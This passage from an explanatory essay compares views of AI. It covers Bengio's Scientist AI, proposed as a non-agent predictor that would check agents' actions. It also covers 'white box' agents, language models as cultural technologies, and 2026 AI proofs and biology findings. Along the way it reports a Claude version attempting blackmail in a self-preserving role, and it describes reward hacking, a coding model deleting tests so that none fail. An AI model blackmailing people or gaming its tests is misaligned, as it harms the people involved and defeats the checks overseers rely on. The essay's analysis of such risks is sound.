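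The proof is short, and its value depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly, and that the figure for the chatbot is only an illustration, because real mistakes need not be independent. They specify what converting text into claims must achieve, but they give no finished algorithm for it and leave testing to future work. In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments gave 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to develop the system, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. In November Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under construction. Scientist AI is so far supported by a mathematical argument, but nobody has demonstrated that it can match an agent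 at any task.

The proposal by Bengio and colleagues partly answers Gwern's technical argument. They argue that scientists can use probability estimates to choose experiments without training an agent by trial and error. In the problem of the harmful dose, the predictor would only need to estimate where the threshold lies, and a few lines of ordinary code could pick the next dose. But the rule against rewarding consequences also prevents developers from training the predictor as AlphaGo was trained in its second stage, by acting and learning from the outcome. Developers would give up one of the field's most productive methods, and nobody yet knows how much capability they would lose.

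The 2025 paper warns that someone could turn the system into an agent, much as Tallinn described to Karnofsky. It says global coordination is the only solution to the race between companies and between countries, and expresses the hope that coordination will be easier if people can get many of the benefits of AI without agents. BetaKit reports that LawZero chose to be a non-profit to shield itself from market and government pressure. That protects LawZero's own decisions, but it gives a bank or a software company no reason to buy a predictor when a rival sells an agent.

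Using Scientist AI as a check on agents fits the market much better. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an arrangement in which an agent might propose installing a software patch and the predictor would forecast the likely consequences. If each automated check took two seconds, checking every step of the 200-step task would add less than seven minutes. This is probably the best answer to the problem of the slow human reviewer, but by making agents safer to use, it would also encourage their use. Bengio says in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that the checker must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so someone has to pay to train it on the scale of the leading models.

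### Agents that show their work

Narayanan and Gabriel Unger, an economist at Stanford University, accept that people will use agents, but they want developers to build a different kind that works with people. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026), they argue that AI is not inherently a project for replacing workers. They attribute the current emphasis on replacement to economic incentives and the culture of computer science, and they propose a research programme for developing such agents.

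Unger and Narayanan call one of their goals the "white box agent". Most current systems are black boxes, which developers judge by their final output. A white box agent would show its sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as it worked, so that a person could step in at any point. Developers lack the data to build such agents for most professions. A model trained on a thousand Renaissance paintings, but not on the sketches and revisions behind them, can produce a similar picture but cannot take a student through the making of one. Programming is the exception, because public code repositories record how programmers built their software step by step. Unger and Narayanan ask readers to imagine that those repositories had never existed and that coding agents produced only finished programs in machine code. Engineers could not read or change these programs, and they think such agents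 would replace engineers instead of extending what engineers can do.

Another goal is speed. If an agent takes 20 minutes to answer each question, people can't have a conversation with it and can only delegate work to it and wait.

This agenda responds to competition by making the human step faster. If a clearer agent cut each approval in the 200-step task from five minutes to one, approving every step would take 3.3 hours instead of 16.7. That is still far slower than hardly checking at all, so a firm would choose it only if the person's improvements to the result were worth more than the time lost. Unger and Narayanan say that a small but growing number of businesses are starting to agree with them after disappointing attempts at automation, and they propose to change the direction of AI from the bottom up, through the market. If those businesses are right about what is profitable, competition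 would favour keeping people involved.

That may not last in any given trade, as the chess players found. Unger and Narayanan also point out that companies are already recording how people work in order to automate it. Meta, for instance, is studying its own employees. Firms could use the same records to train a white box agent, but they could still stop asking their staff to inspect how it works.

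## What does it mean to call a language model a cultural technology?

Unger and Narayanan attribute the success of coding agents to public code repositories, where programmers had recorded their work step by step. Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans think everything a language model does depends similarly on what a great many people have written down, and that its main use is to let other people draw on that writing. For Karnofsky and Gwern, the central question was whether a system advises or acts. Farrell and his co-authors care more about whose knowledge the system passes on and what gets lost in the process.

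### From speech to search engines

People are unusually good at learning from one another's experience, and Farrell and colleagues think this may explain our species' success. A child can learn from others that a berry is poisonous without eating it. Pictures, writing, print, film and video later carried such lessons to people far away or not yet born. As the material piled up, people created libraries, newspapers and eventually search engines to help them find things in it. Some of these inventions had large political effects. Better printing in the 18th century let new ideas spread quickly and, according to Farrell and colleagues, played an important part in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution.

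Every technology is cultural in a weak sense, because people have to teach one another to use it. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), the statistician Shalizi reserves the term for technologies that change how people pass on what they know. By his definition, a printed manual on ploughing is a cultural technology, but a plough is not, even though farmers hand down the skill of using it.

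Farrell and colleagues regard a language model as more than a faster library because it produces new text from patterns in existing text. Library catalogues and search engines help people find what others have already written, whereas a language model can rewrite a plain argument in flowery metaphors or reduce ornate prose to a few simple sentences.

Shalizi describes what a language model contains using the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to a person and dies with her, and intellect, the common stock of signs, methods and habits that intelligent people leave behind. Inventing the alphabet took intelligence, but learning it takes very little, and many intelligent people, including Charlemagne, never learned it. Shalizi thinks a language model has absorbed nearly all the formulas, templates and stereotypes of written culture, and so gives its users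 intellect without intelligence. Shalizi (2026) calls this the mechanization of tradition in *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, a talk to a workshop on AI and culture. A blog post about the talk, *Cosma Shalizi Is Aware of All Internet Traditions*, prefers that description to "artificial intelligence" because it discourages people from imagining personalities inside data centres.

### The applicant's cover letter

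The main example is someone who asks a chatbot to help with a job application. Suppose a nurse is applying for a hospital job. She pastes in the advertisement and her work history and asks for a cover letter. The model has learned from other people's letters what usually follows such material: a greeting, a sentence naming the post, a paragraph about experience and a polite close. The workers who rated earlier answers influenced its tone. The nurse changes two sentences and sends the letter.

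According to Farrell and colleagues, she has entered a relationship, through the model, with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the raters, though she probably thinks she has dealt only with a machine. Shalizi adds the people who wrote handbooks on job-hunting. Someone with access to the model and its training text can measure this relationship with influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of a given output would change if one training document had counted for slightly more. Lanier's proposal to trace and perhaps pay the people behind a result would need a technique like this.

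The example shows convincingly where the letter comes from, but it is weaker evidence about what the model is, since a human careers adviser also learned the form by reading other people's letters. Shalizi grants that much human writing is formulaic, and thinks it is often better for it. Scientific papers in the same field, for example, follow much the same plan, so a reader can quickly check which chemicals the researchers used. Dependence on other people's writing therefore can't be what separates a model from a person. The distinction rests on a further claim, that people also perceive the world and invent goals.

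The earlier applicants received nothing for their part in the nurse's letter. Writers and publishers have long quarrelled over who profits. They need each other, but each does better when the other charges less. Farrell and colleagues expect this quarrel to become more severe, because a few companies own models that process everybody's writing at once.

### What a price, a census category and a model leave out

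The "social" half of the argument rests on coarse-graining, which means summarizing something complex by keeping some features and dropping the rest. Many different situations can have the same lossy summary, so nobody can work back from the summary to the original situation.

The economist Friedrich Hayek described prices in this way. Farrell and Shalizi illustrate his point with a car battery manufacturer, in a passage that Brad DeLong quotes in *Þe Music to þe Zombie Dance of Human Society Changes Its Key*. The manufacturer needs to know what lithium costs and what she can do with it, but not how anyone processes it. If the price doubles, she will use less, whether the cause is a flooded mine or a rival's large order. The price reflects how scarce lithium is, but not why. It also leaves out harm to people outside the sale, such as the damage from carbon emissions. A carbon tax can add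 some of that harm to the price, but only a government can impose one.

A census category does something similar for officials, who cannot know every household. If a form has one box for "employed", a ministry can quickly compare employment in two cities. But the box also groups a surgeon with a student who works on Saturdays, and a policy based on the count may suit neither.

These simplifications also redistribute money. Farrell and Shalizi take an example from William Cronon's history of the Chicago grain trade. Nineteenth-century merchants sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers could trust a shipment without inspecting it. Suppose the top grade allowed up to 2 per cent dirt. One farmer brings grain with 1 per cent and gets the top price, while another brings grain with 3 per cent and gets less. The owner of the grain elevator mixes the two in equal parts, which gives 2 per cent,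 then sells all of it as top grade and keeps the difference, without breaking any rules. The farmers felt robbed, but found it hard to organise against such a technical-looking system.

A language model is a coarse-graining of its training text, which means that it keeps common patterns and tends to lose rare ones. Shalizi compares part of the process to partial pooling, a statistical method in which the estimate for a rare case draws partly on similar cases. In a simple version, the estimate is (n × own rate + k × general rate) / (n + k), where n is the number of examples of the rare case and k sets how much to borrow from the others. Suppose that applicants in one small trade always name the person who trained them in their application letters, that 1 in 100 other applicants does so, and that k is 97. With only three letters from that trade, the estimated chance of such a sentence is about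 4 per cent. With 9,903 letters, it would be 99 per cent. A language model doesn't calculate this formula, but it does treat different contexts as alike, which lets it respond sensibly to requests that never appeared in its training text. This also makes the letters it writes for the small trade look like everyone else's.

A larger model trained on more text can reduce the loss by learning conventions that a smaller one missed. But some knowledge is not in the text at all. In his talk, Shalizi says that models serve unwritten languages, secretive groups and anything genuinely new badly. Farrell and Shalizi also point out that nobody fully understands which differences a model ignores, and that some of its internal groupings may match no human concept. A person it treats unfairly could find it even harder than the farmers did to explain how.

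### AI in a government office

Farrell and Shalizi borrow much of their account of bureaucracy from Herbert Simon, a political scientist who was also a founder of AI. Simon saw an office and a computer program as two kinds of information processing. By January 1956 he and Allen Newell had written the Logic Theorist, one of the first AI programs, but their computer had not arrived. So they gave index cards to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students, and each person acted as one part of the program. As Shalizi retells it, the group proved theorems by following the cards.

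Some advocates of AI in government take the similarity to mean that software can replace officials. They think each layer of officials distorts a leader's orders, while an AI would carry them out exactly. Shortly after the 2024 American election, a person close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the federal government, told Farrell or Shalizi that firing large numbers of experts would not harm national security. The person said that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all tasks, would arrive in 2026 and make most of the experts' jobs unnecessary.

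Farrell and Shalizi reply that much of an official's work is choosing between aims that have no common measure. In the 1930s the Work Projects Administration, an American employment agency, was supposed both to relieve the unemployed at once and to stimulate the wider economy. A program can maximise a weighted sum of these two aims once somebody supplies the weights, but officials and politicians disagreed about what the weights should be. A language model will suggest weights if a user asks for them, but no agreed test can show that it chose well.

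This is a strong objection to replacing officials. It applies much less to the many tasks where the aims are settled, and Farrell and Shalizi expect real benefits there. For example, the branches of the American armed services so often use different words for the same thing, or the same word for different things, that the Department of Defense has a programme to standardise its terms. Language models translate between such jargons very well. Sometimes, though, two services use different words because they do the job differently, and a smooth translation would hide this until an operation went wrong.

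Better summaries may not give leaders much more control, either. Senior officials in China have judged provincial administrators by economic growth, and the administrators have responded by manipulating the figures. If Beijing used a language model to assess them instead, the administrators could have their staff write documents designed to mislead the model. Believing such reports can be disastrous. Under Mao, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central government took grain based on them, and more than 30 million people starved.

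Officials could use a language model to summarise thousands of public comments on a proposed rule. It would group the common complaints well, but might miss the one letter from an engineer who has noticed a fault nobody else has seen. Officials could also ask it to list the letters that fit no group, and someone should test how well this works before concluding that it can't be done. Farrell and Shalizi offer historical cases and reasoning about statistical models, but few measurements of AI in real offices. Their one forecast, made hesitantly, is that bureaucracies using language models will be harder to control than critics fear and supporters hope.

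### Why the authors deny that a model is an agent

Farrell and colleagues describe an agent as something that perceives and acts on a changing world, builds new models of it, revises them as evidence comes in, and sets itself new goals. People and other animals do all this. Markets, libraries and language models depend on it because they pass on what people have discovered. Part of the evidence for this view comes from Gopnik's experiments, which compare how well children and language models find out how unfamiliar things work.

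In their account, a language model only samples from patterns in text. They say it makes things up because it has no conception of truth and falsity. It produces a false statement as readily as an equally likely true one. Training a bigger model on more text makes the patterns more accurate but doesn't add perception or goals. They allow that artificial agents may be possible one day and note that some robots are already attempts at something similar, but in March 2025 they judged all such systems to be very far from human abilities.

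Shalizi writes more bluntly in his post of April 2025 that a language model doesn't have goals even in the way a thermostat does. He argues that telling it to "be an agent" only makes it produce the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent. He thinks fearing an uncontrollable language model makes about as much sense as having nightmares about "card catalogs going feral".

The comparison with a thermostat supports Shalizi's argument about language models, but the argument leaves open what to say about agents built from them. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off. A language model by itself has nothing to measure and no setting to reach. But if an engineer puts it in a scaffold that runs a set of tests after every edit and continues until they pass, the whole system has at least as much of a goal as a thermostat,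 although a person chose that goal.

Denying that a language model is an agent does not imply that it is safe. Farrell and Shalizi hold that markets and bureaucracies, like language models, lack intentionality, meaning that they have no beliefs or purposes, even though the people in them do. A market can still close every factory in a town without anyone intending it. Someone can therefore accept that a language model has no desires and still reasonably fear its effects on a profession or a government.

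### Why people see an agent anyway

People find large impersonal systems hard to think about, so they turn them into characters. They talk about what the market wants, and the law treats companies as persons for some purposes. Storytellers have always taught lessons through invented agents, and Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors to Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit. Similarly, programmers in Silicon Valley picture a shoggoth, a rebellious monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, hiding behind the friendly chatbot. In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, Farrell and Shalizi (2023) trace the image's popularity to the fear of an inhuman intelligence that might displace or destroy people.

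The anthropologist Scott Atran offers a deeper reason in his work on religion. Noticing predators quickly helps animals survive, so evolution has made people ready to detect agents on slight evidence, such as a face in the clouds or a voice in the wind. Speech is far stronger evidence, because until recently anyone who heard a fluent sentence could safely assume a person had composed it.

This instinct explains why people would see an agent in a chatbot even if there were none. It can't show that there is none, because the same instinct also responds when a real animal is in the bushes. An argument that chatbots aren't agents has to be based on how the systems work and what they do.

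### How this differs from steam and electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, but Farrell and colleagues say that the effects of cultural and social technologies differ markedly from those of steam or electricity. Knowing that something is a cultural technology is not enough to predict how large its effects will be. Farrell and colleagues say that Wikipedia, a new cultural technology, may have had limited effects, while print helped to transform whole societies.

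The two comparisons raise different questions. Suppose an insurance company starts using a language model to summarise claims. Someone thinking of electricity would ask how long the company will need to reorganise its work and how much it will save. Someone thinking of bureaucracy would ask which claims the summaries describe badly, whether managers stop reading the originals, and whether customers can challenge a summary they never see. The company could reorganise quickly and save a lot of money even if the summaries describe many claims badly and customers have no way to challenge them.

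Farrell and colleagues also ask whether AI will make culture more uniform, a question that hardly arises for steam power. The sociologist Max Weber feared that markets and bureaucracies would make life uniform and lifeless. John Stuart Mill thought trade would do the opposite by introducing people to other ways of living. A model that works best on common material could produce the uniformity Weber feared. Farrell and colleagues suggest exploring whether developers might counter this by building several models with different outlooks and having them debate one another, but they give no results.

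Farrell and his co-authors disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor less than the contrast with steam suggests. Both groups reject superintelligence as a guide to policy and look to history instead. Farrell and Shalizi place AI in a "Long Industrial Revolution", in which offices, statistics and large markets mattered as well as engines. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise that factory owners who installed electric motors also had to reorganise their workers. They treat such reorganisation mainly as a reason why benefits arrive slowly, while Farrell and his co-authors treat the reorganisation of knowledge and power as the main effect.

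### Four versions of the view

*Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (Farrell, 2025) distinguishes four versions of the cultural technology view. The first, which Farrell calls "Gopnikism", treats culture as useful information about the world that people discover by experiment and then pass on. According to Gopnikism, language models are better at passing information on than at discovering it, because they have no direct contact with the world.

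Interactionism, which draws on the anthropologist Dan Sperber, is about how human minds receive what a model produces. One worry is that a model's mistakes are unusually believable, because it gives the most likely answer and the truth is often odd. Other researchers in the same tradition are more hopeful, because people are fairly good at spotting flaws in arguments that aren't their own.

The structuralist view follows Leif Weatherby's *Language Machines*, which argues that the most important properties of language depend neither on the world it describes nor on what speakers intend. Gopnik sees a model's isolation from the world as a defect, while Weatherby thinks it makes the model interesting, because the model produces real culture with no intention behind it.

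The fourth variant comes from an article in *Nature* by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, who describe a chatbot's conversation as role play. In their example, the game of Twenty Questions, a human player picks an object before answering questions about it, but a language model doesn't. Each answer the model gives rules out some objects, and when the other player gives up, it names one that fits all its answers. On another run it might name a different one. Similarly, a chatbot has many possible characters rather than one settled character, and the conversation gradually narrows them down.

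These variants differ in how firmly they reject agency. Gopnikism denies outright that present models are agents, interactionism explains why people imagine that they are, and structuralism treats the question as unimportant. Shanahan thinks it isn't very useful yet to attribute beliefs to language models, but he expects the line between playing a role and really having it to blur as systems act in the world. In *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung*, Farrell later added humanism, a loose family of views that oppose language models as an alien replacement for human culture. He had left it out because he could not work out how it fit with the other four, though he is sympathetic to some versions of it. He argues that a model is the tradition a storyteller draws on, without a storyteller to shape the tale for the people in front of her.

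Farrell and Shalizi have since made role play central to how they explain AI agents. *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026), first published in The Economist that October, starts from the singers whom the scholars Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded in Yugoslavia in the 1930s. The singers could not read, and performed epics that lasted for hours. They put each performance together from stock heroes, phrases and scenes instead of memorising it, so no two were the same. A language model generates text in a similar way. *Agentic AI is myth set in motion* (Farrell, 2026) explains that the scaffold lets the story have effects, since the result of each command becomes the next part of the story. For example, an agent working on a theorem writes a proof, submits it to Lean (a programming language that checks proofs) and continues from the result.

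This account also explains some bad behaviour by language models. Farrell and Shalizi report that when a version of Claude tried to blackmail people, Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that depicts AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. The model had taken up a role familiar from that text. In April 2025 Shalizi found the idea of a dangerous language model as silly as the idea of a feral card catalogue, but he and Farrell ended their October 2026 essay by advising readers, half in jest, to start praying for survival.

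They still hold that everything the agent does comes from human writing, but the example of Lean is some evidence against this. People wrote the mathematics and the checking program, but nobody has written down whether a new proof is correct. The agent finds out by running the proof through the checker, which gives it a small part of the contact with the world that, according to Gopnik, language models lack.

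## Can a cultural technology discover new things and pursue goals?

Gopnik thinks language models are better at passing on knowledge than at discovering it, and part of her evidence comes from young children. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) gave children, adults and language models problems that nobody could solve by recalling what people usually do. They define imitation as applying existing knowledge to similar cases, and innovation as going beyond it, often by trying things out. For example, someone who has reached a shelf with a two-foot ladder can easily infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher shelf, but seeing that a teapot can do the job of a compass is a bigger step.

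### Teapots and blickets

In one experiment, participants had to choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. People associate rulers with compasses, but the teapot is the right choice because they can trace round its bottom. To test imitation, the researchers offered the same objects and asked which went best with the compass, where the right answer was the ruler. They tested 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults. Then they gave five language models the same questions as text, asking each question six times, once for each order of the options.

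| Participant | Familiar pairing, % correct | Improvised tool, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9 | 95.7 |
| Children | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4 | 83.3 | 75.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8 | 45.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9 | 8.9 |

Someone choosing at random would score 33 per cent. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 did far worse than that on improvised tools, presumably because people so often mention rulers and compasses together. OpenAI's later model GPT-4 came within 9 points of the children. That gap has a standard error of about 5 points, so it could be due to chance. The 20-point gap between GPT-4 and the adults almost certainly isn't. These scores are old, and the improvement from text-davinci-003 to GPT-4 is a good reason not to assume that a 2026 model would choose the ruler.

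Another experiment used a "blicket detector", a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain blocks, called blickets, on it. The researchers invented the machine and the word so that nobody could answer from memory. Suppose a red block and a blue block each do nothing alone but light the machine together. A child has to work out that this machine needs two blickets at once, so a yellow block that does nothing alone might still be a blicket. Even four-year-olds discovered how the machine worked by trying out blocks. When the researchers described the children's trials in words to ChatGPT and to Google's PaLM and LaMDA, the models failed to infer the right kind of rule. Two programs that learn by trial and error also struggled, although they had practised on every kind of rule beforehand.

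Yiu and colleagues wanted to find out which abilities a system can get from text and images alone, and did not claim to settle whether a language model is an intelligent agent. They accepted that systems that act and learn from the results may come closer to seeking the truth. They also noticed that some models cited the team's own published articles on blickets, so even a correct answer might only show that the model's training data included descriptions of the experiment.

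### Training by results

Developers now train language models partly by trial and error too. This is the main technical objection to calling them cultural technologies. The method is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives a reward that depends on the result. For mathematics or programming, developers give the model a problem, let it make many attempts and have a program check each one. In the simplest version, they then change each number inside the model in proportion to

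(r − b) × ∇ log p

where r is the reward for an attempt, b is the average reward, and ∇ log p is the direction of change that would make the attempt more probable. Attempts that do better than average become more likely and the rest become less likely. Nothing in the formula depends on whether a person ever wrote anything similar.

Training on the ratings of human workers teaches a model what people like, and Yiu and colleagues suggest that such ratings may be a form of cultural transmission. A proof checker, by contrast, accepts a proof only if every step follows, whatever anyone thinks of it.

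The objection seriously weakens one claim in the *Science* article, where Farrell and colleagues wrote that large models simply sample and generate text and images. A model trained against a checker still samples, but from probabilities that depend partly on which answers were right.

A defender could reply that the training only selects among answers the model could already give, since developers can't reward an attempt that never occurs. This is true, but the training can turn an answer the model would almost never give into one it gives often. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a model trained only on text gets each step right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success to 95 per cent per step, it will do so more than a third of the time. Few people would say that the model already knew the proof before this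 practice.

Much of the original description still holds, however. People write the checker, choose the problems and supply the text without which the model would hardly ever succeed. Many subjects also have no checker. Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life sciences work, explains in SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs* that biology often has "no single unambiguous source of truth" to train on. A model that drafts a letter of condolence still relies almost entirely on what people have written and what raters preferred.

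Reinforcement learning also weakens Shalizi's argument that a model told to be an agent is only continuing a text. Training reinforces whatever behavior is rewarded, including behavior the developers never thought of. For example, a coding model that is rewarded when no test fails can succeed by repairing the program or by deleting the tests. If it learns to delete the tests, it has acquired a tendency that nobody asked for and that it need not have copied from any text. This still falls short of what Farrell and colleagues require of an agent, which is to design new goals for itself.

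### New theorems

Unsolved problems in mathematics are a much harder test of novelty than improvised tools, because nobody has written down the answers. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the unit distance problem, which is to find the most pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a plane. In *AI #169*, the blogger thezvi called it the first truly impressive mathematical result from AI. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* later reported that each month agents were solving several of the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open, some of them decades old.

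On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The same day, it announced that a model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. According to the full hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. The function is closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed.

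On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with an internal version of Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. Two organisations that support Lean and its shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified it the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent checkers on a copy of the proof that could not execute hidden code. They also confirmed that the proof was of the right theorem, since a flawless proof of a slightly different statement would not prove the hypothesis. Their certificate covers the original hypothesis, but Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

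A checker can establish that a proof is valid but not how original it is. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says the quasi-Riemann proof uses many ideas that people had toyed with but never managed to put together. At first glance, he thought Claude and Alpöge's proof used completely different ideas. That is an early impression of an enormous document, and the Fields Medal winner James Maynard notes in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands the proof. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, expects translating it into ordinary mathematics to take a while.

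The mathematician Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that this may be his field's "Move 37". AlphaGo played that move against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and experts found it bizarre until they saw how good it was. The comparison is apt because AlphaGo had also learned from results.

People still contributed a good deal. Alpöge chose the problem and, by his own account, directed the work towards a promising approach. Claude then made technical advances that required more knowledge of some of the mathematics than Alpöge had. The proof also builds on Mathlib, which people wrote over many years.

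Yiu and colleagues concluded in 2023 that large language models can help people to innovate but "are not innovators themselves". The second claim is no longer credible for the systems that produced these proofs. But they also wrote that machines may need more than large amounts of language and images, and these systems could also test their attempts. The mathematical results of 2026 are therefore compatible with their theory of where innovation comes from, and may support it.

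### The enzyme dispute

A program can't check a claim about a virus by logic alone, as it can a proof. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI agents at its new biology laboratory had discovered a new enzyme system. The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which read RNA and make matching DNA. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five examples and asked them to look for interesting new ones in databases of gene sequences. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them down to 20.

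One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in jumbo phages, a group of viruses that infect bacteria. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said the AI independently retrieved raw data from a 2022 experiment on infected microbes. The data showed high levels of RNA from the repeats, which suggested that the enzyme depends on that RNA. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases, and said its AI had taken "the first steps of a biological discovery on its own".

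Anthropic claimed only to have recognised the pattern beside the enzyme. It acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme itself, as NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* points out. Researchers have not established what the system does or whether it can edit genes, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work.

Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. He had come across the enzymes in 2022, and a company he advised filed a patent that included them the next year. His group had not yet published its findings, but it had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre had shown Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes, and the group had shared its unpublished analysis of the same 2022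 data. He worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its molecular biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no published work describing the system.

Mestre has a strong claim to being first. Reporters saw messages and figures documenting his research, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said he and others had been discussing these enzymes with Mestre for years. But the agents did not necessarily copy him, and they may have made the discovery independently, as a student can prove a theorem without knowing that somebody else proved it a century ago. How the agents came to notice the repeats matters more for judging the cultural technology framing than who was first.

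If Mestre's drafts had influenced the model, despite Anthropic's denial, it would be a very clear example of a cultural technology, passing one group's knowledge to another without credit and without either group realising it. If the denial is right, the agents found the pattern in DNA sequences, which no person composed. Mestre points to the close overlap and to how quickly the agents found something so rare. He says the repeats are hard to tell apart from random sequences. He also admits that coincidences happen and that everyone in the field does more or less the same things. The published evidence does not establish that his material reached the agents.

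Anthropic has not described the exact prompts, and releasing them with the agents' records would help. Researchers could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre uploaded his drafts. If the older model found the repeats, there would be little reason to suspect a leak, but a failure would be harder to interpret because older models are usually less capable.

Even by Anthropic's account, people collected the sequences, chose the family of enzymes and ran the laboratory experiments. The agents decided which of thousands of candidates to examine further, which is much more than looking something up. Anthropic also says that Claude has designed proteins that bind to chosen targets. Here too, people had to test the model's work in a laboratory. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside laboratories did the testing,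 but the findings are Anthropic's own and have not been through outside peer review.

### Are these discoveries like a market's?

Defenders of the cultural technology framing can reply that a system need not be an agent to produce something new. Farrell and colleagues observe that prices and election results go beyond what any individual knows. When thousands of growers and bakers trade wheat, they arrive at a price that none of them could have calculated. Markets can also seem purposeful. If a city caps rents, some landlords charge extra for keys or furniture, and the market appears to be evading the law, although nobody planned it.

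The *Science* article also suggested that large models might discover patterns in human knowledge that no single person can see, and recommended using them as maps of unexplored territory. OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof is close to this kind of discovery, if Keating is right that it mostly combines familiar ideas.

The comparison with a market fits the enzyme search less well. Market prices reflect new information because people notice things as they trade, as when a baker sees that customers want rye or a grower sees that a crop is failing. Without those people, prices would stop moving. In the enzyme search, an agent was apparently the first participant to notice the repeats, and the people whose writing trained the model had written it long before. If the agents did some of the perceiving and revising of beliefs themselves, they differ from a market in the respect that Farrell and colleagues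 use to separate agents from cultural technologies.

Defenders can also stretch the comparison until no behaviour by an AI system could prove it wrong. They could answer every new theorem by saying that markets are creative too, and every sign of a goal by saying that markets also look purposeful. The framing might then still be a useful figure of speech, or good advice about what to study, but it would no longer be a testable description.

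Yiu and colleagues took more of a risk by predicting that models trained on text and images would do worse with unfamiliar uses of tools than with familiar ones. A fair retest would need a model that had never learned from results and a new device that no article had described.

There could also be evidence against the *Science* article's view of agents. A system with the use of a laboratory but no assigned question would meet the article's definition of an agent if it chose a question, ran experiments, gave up a belief it had learned from text because the results contradicted it, and then set itself a new aim based on what it had found. Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis and Anthropic's scientists chose reverse transcriptases, so neither case fully meets that definition. But both show AI systems finding their own way to a goal that people have set, which a library catalogue or a price cannot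 do.

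## How fast does the normal technology framing expect change, and is it right so far?

In the autumn of 2026, AI agents could do hours of skilled programming on their own, but about six in ten American firms still told the Census Bureau they didn't use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gaps like this to last for decades, because several slow steps separate a new method from its effects on society.

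### What slows each stage

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the stages of invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention means developing new methods, such as language models, that let computers do more. Innovation means turning those methods into products. Adoption is a decision by a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the broader spread of use, including any changes people make to workplaces, customs and laws along the way. For each stage, they give an example, the evidence that suits it and the things that slow it down in slides about their essay.

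| Stage | Example | Suitable evidence | Speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials of whether a product helps its users | Making a capable model reliable |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Safety, and the time people need to learn |
| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

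Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that herding around fashionable ideas slows AI research, as when researchers neglected neural networks for decades. But they say their forecast would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

Innovation is slower than benchmarks suggest. A benchmark is a standard test with an agreed way of scoring, such as METR's time horizons. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. Researchers can easily test whether a model sorts legal requests by area of law, because each request has a right answer. They find it much harder to test whether a model prepares a good court filing, and automating that task would change the profession far more.

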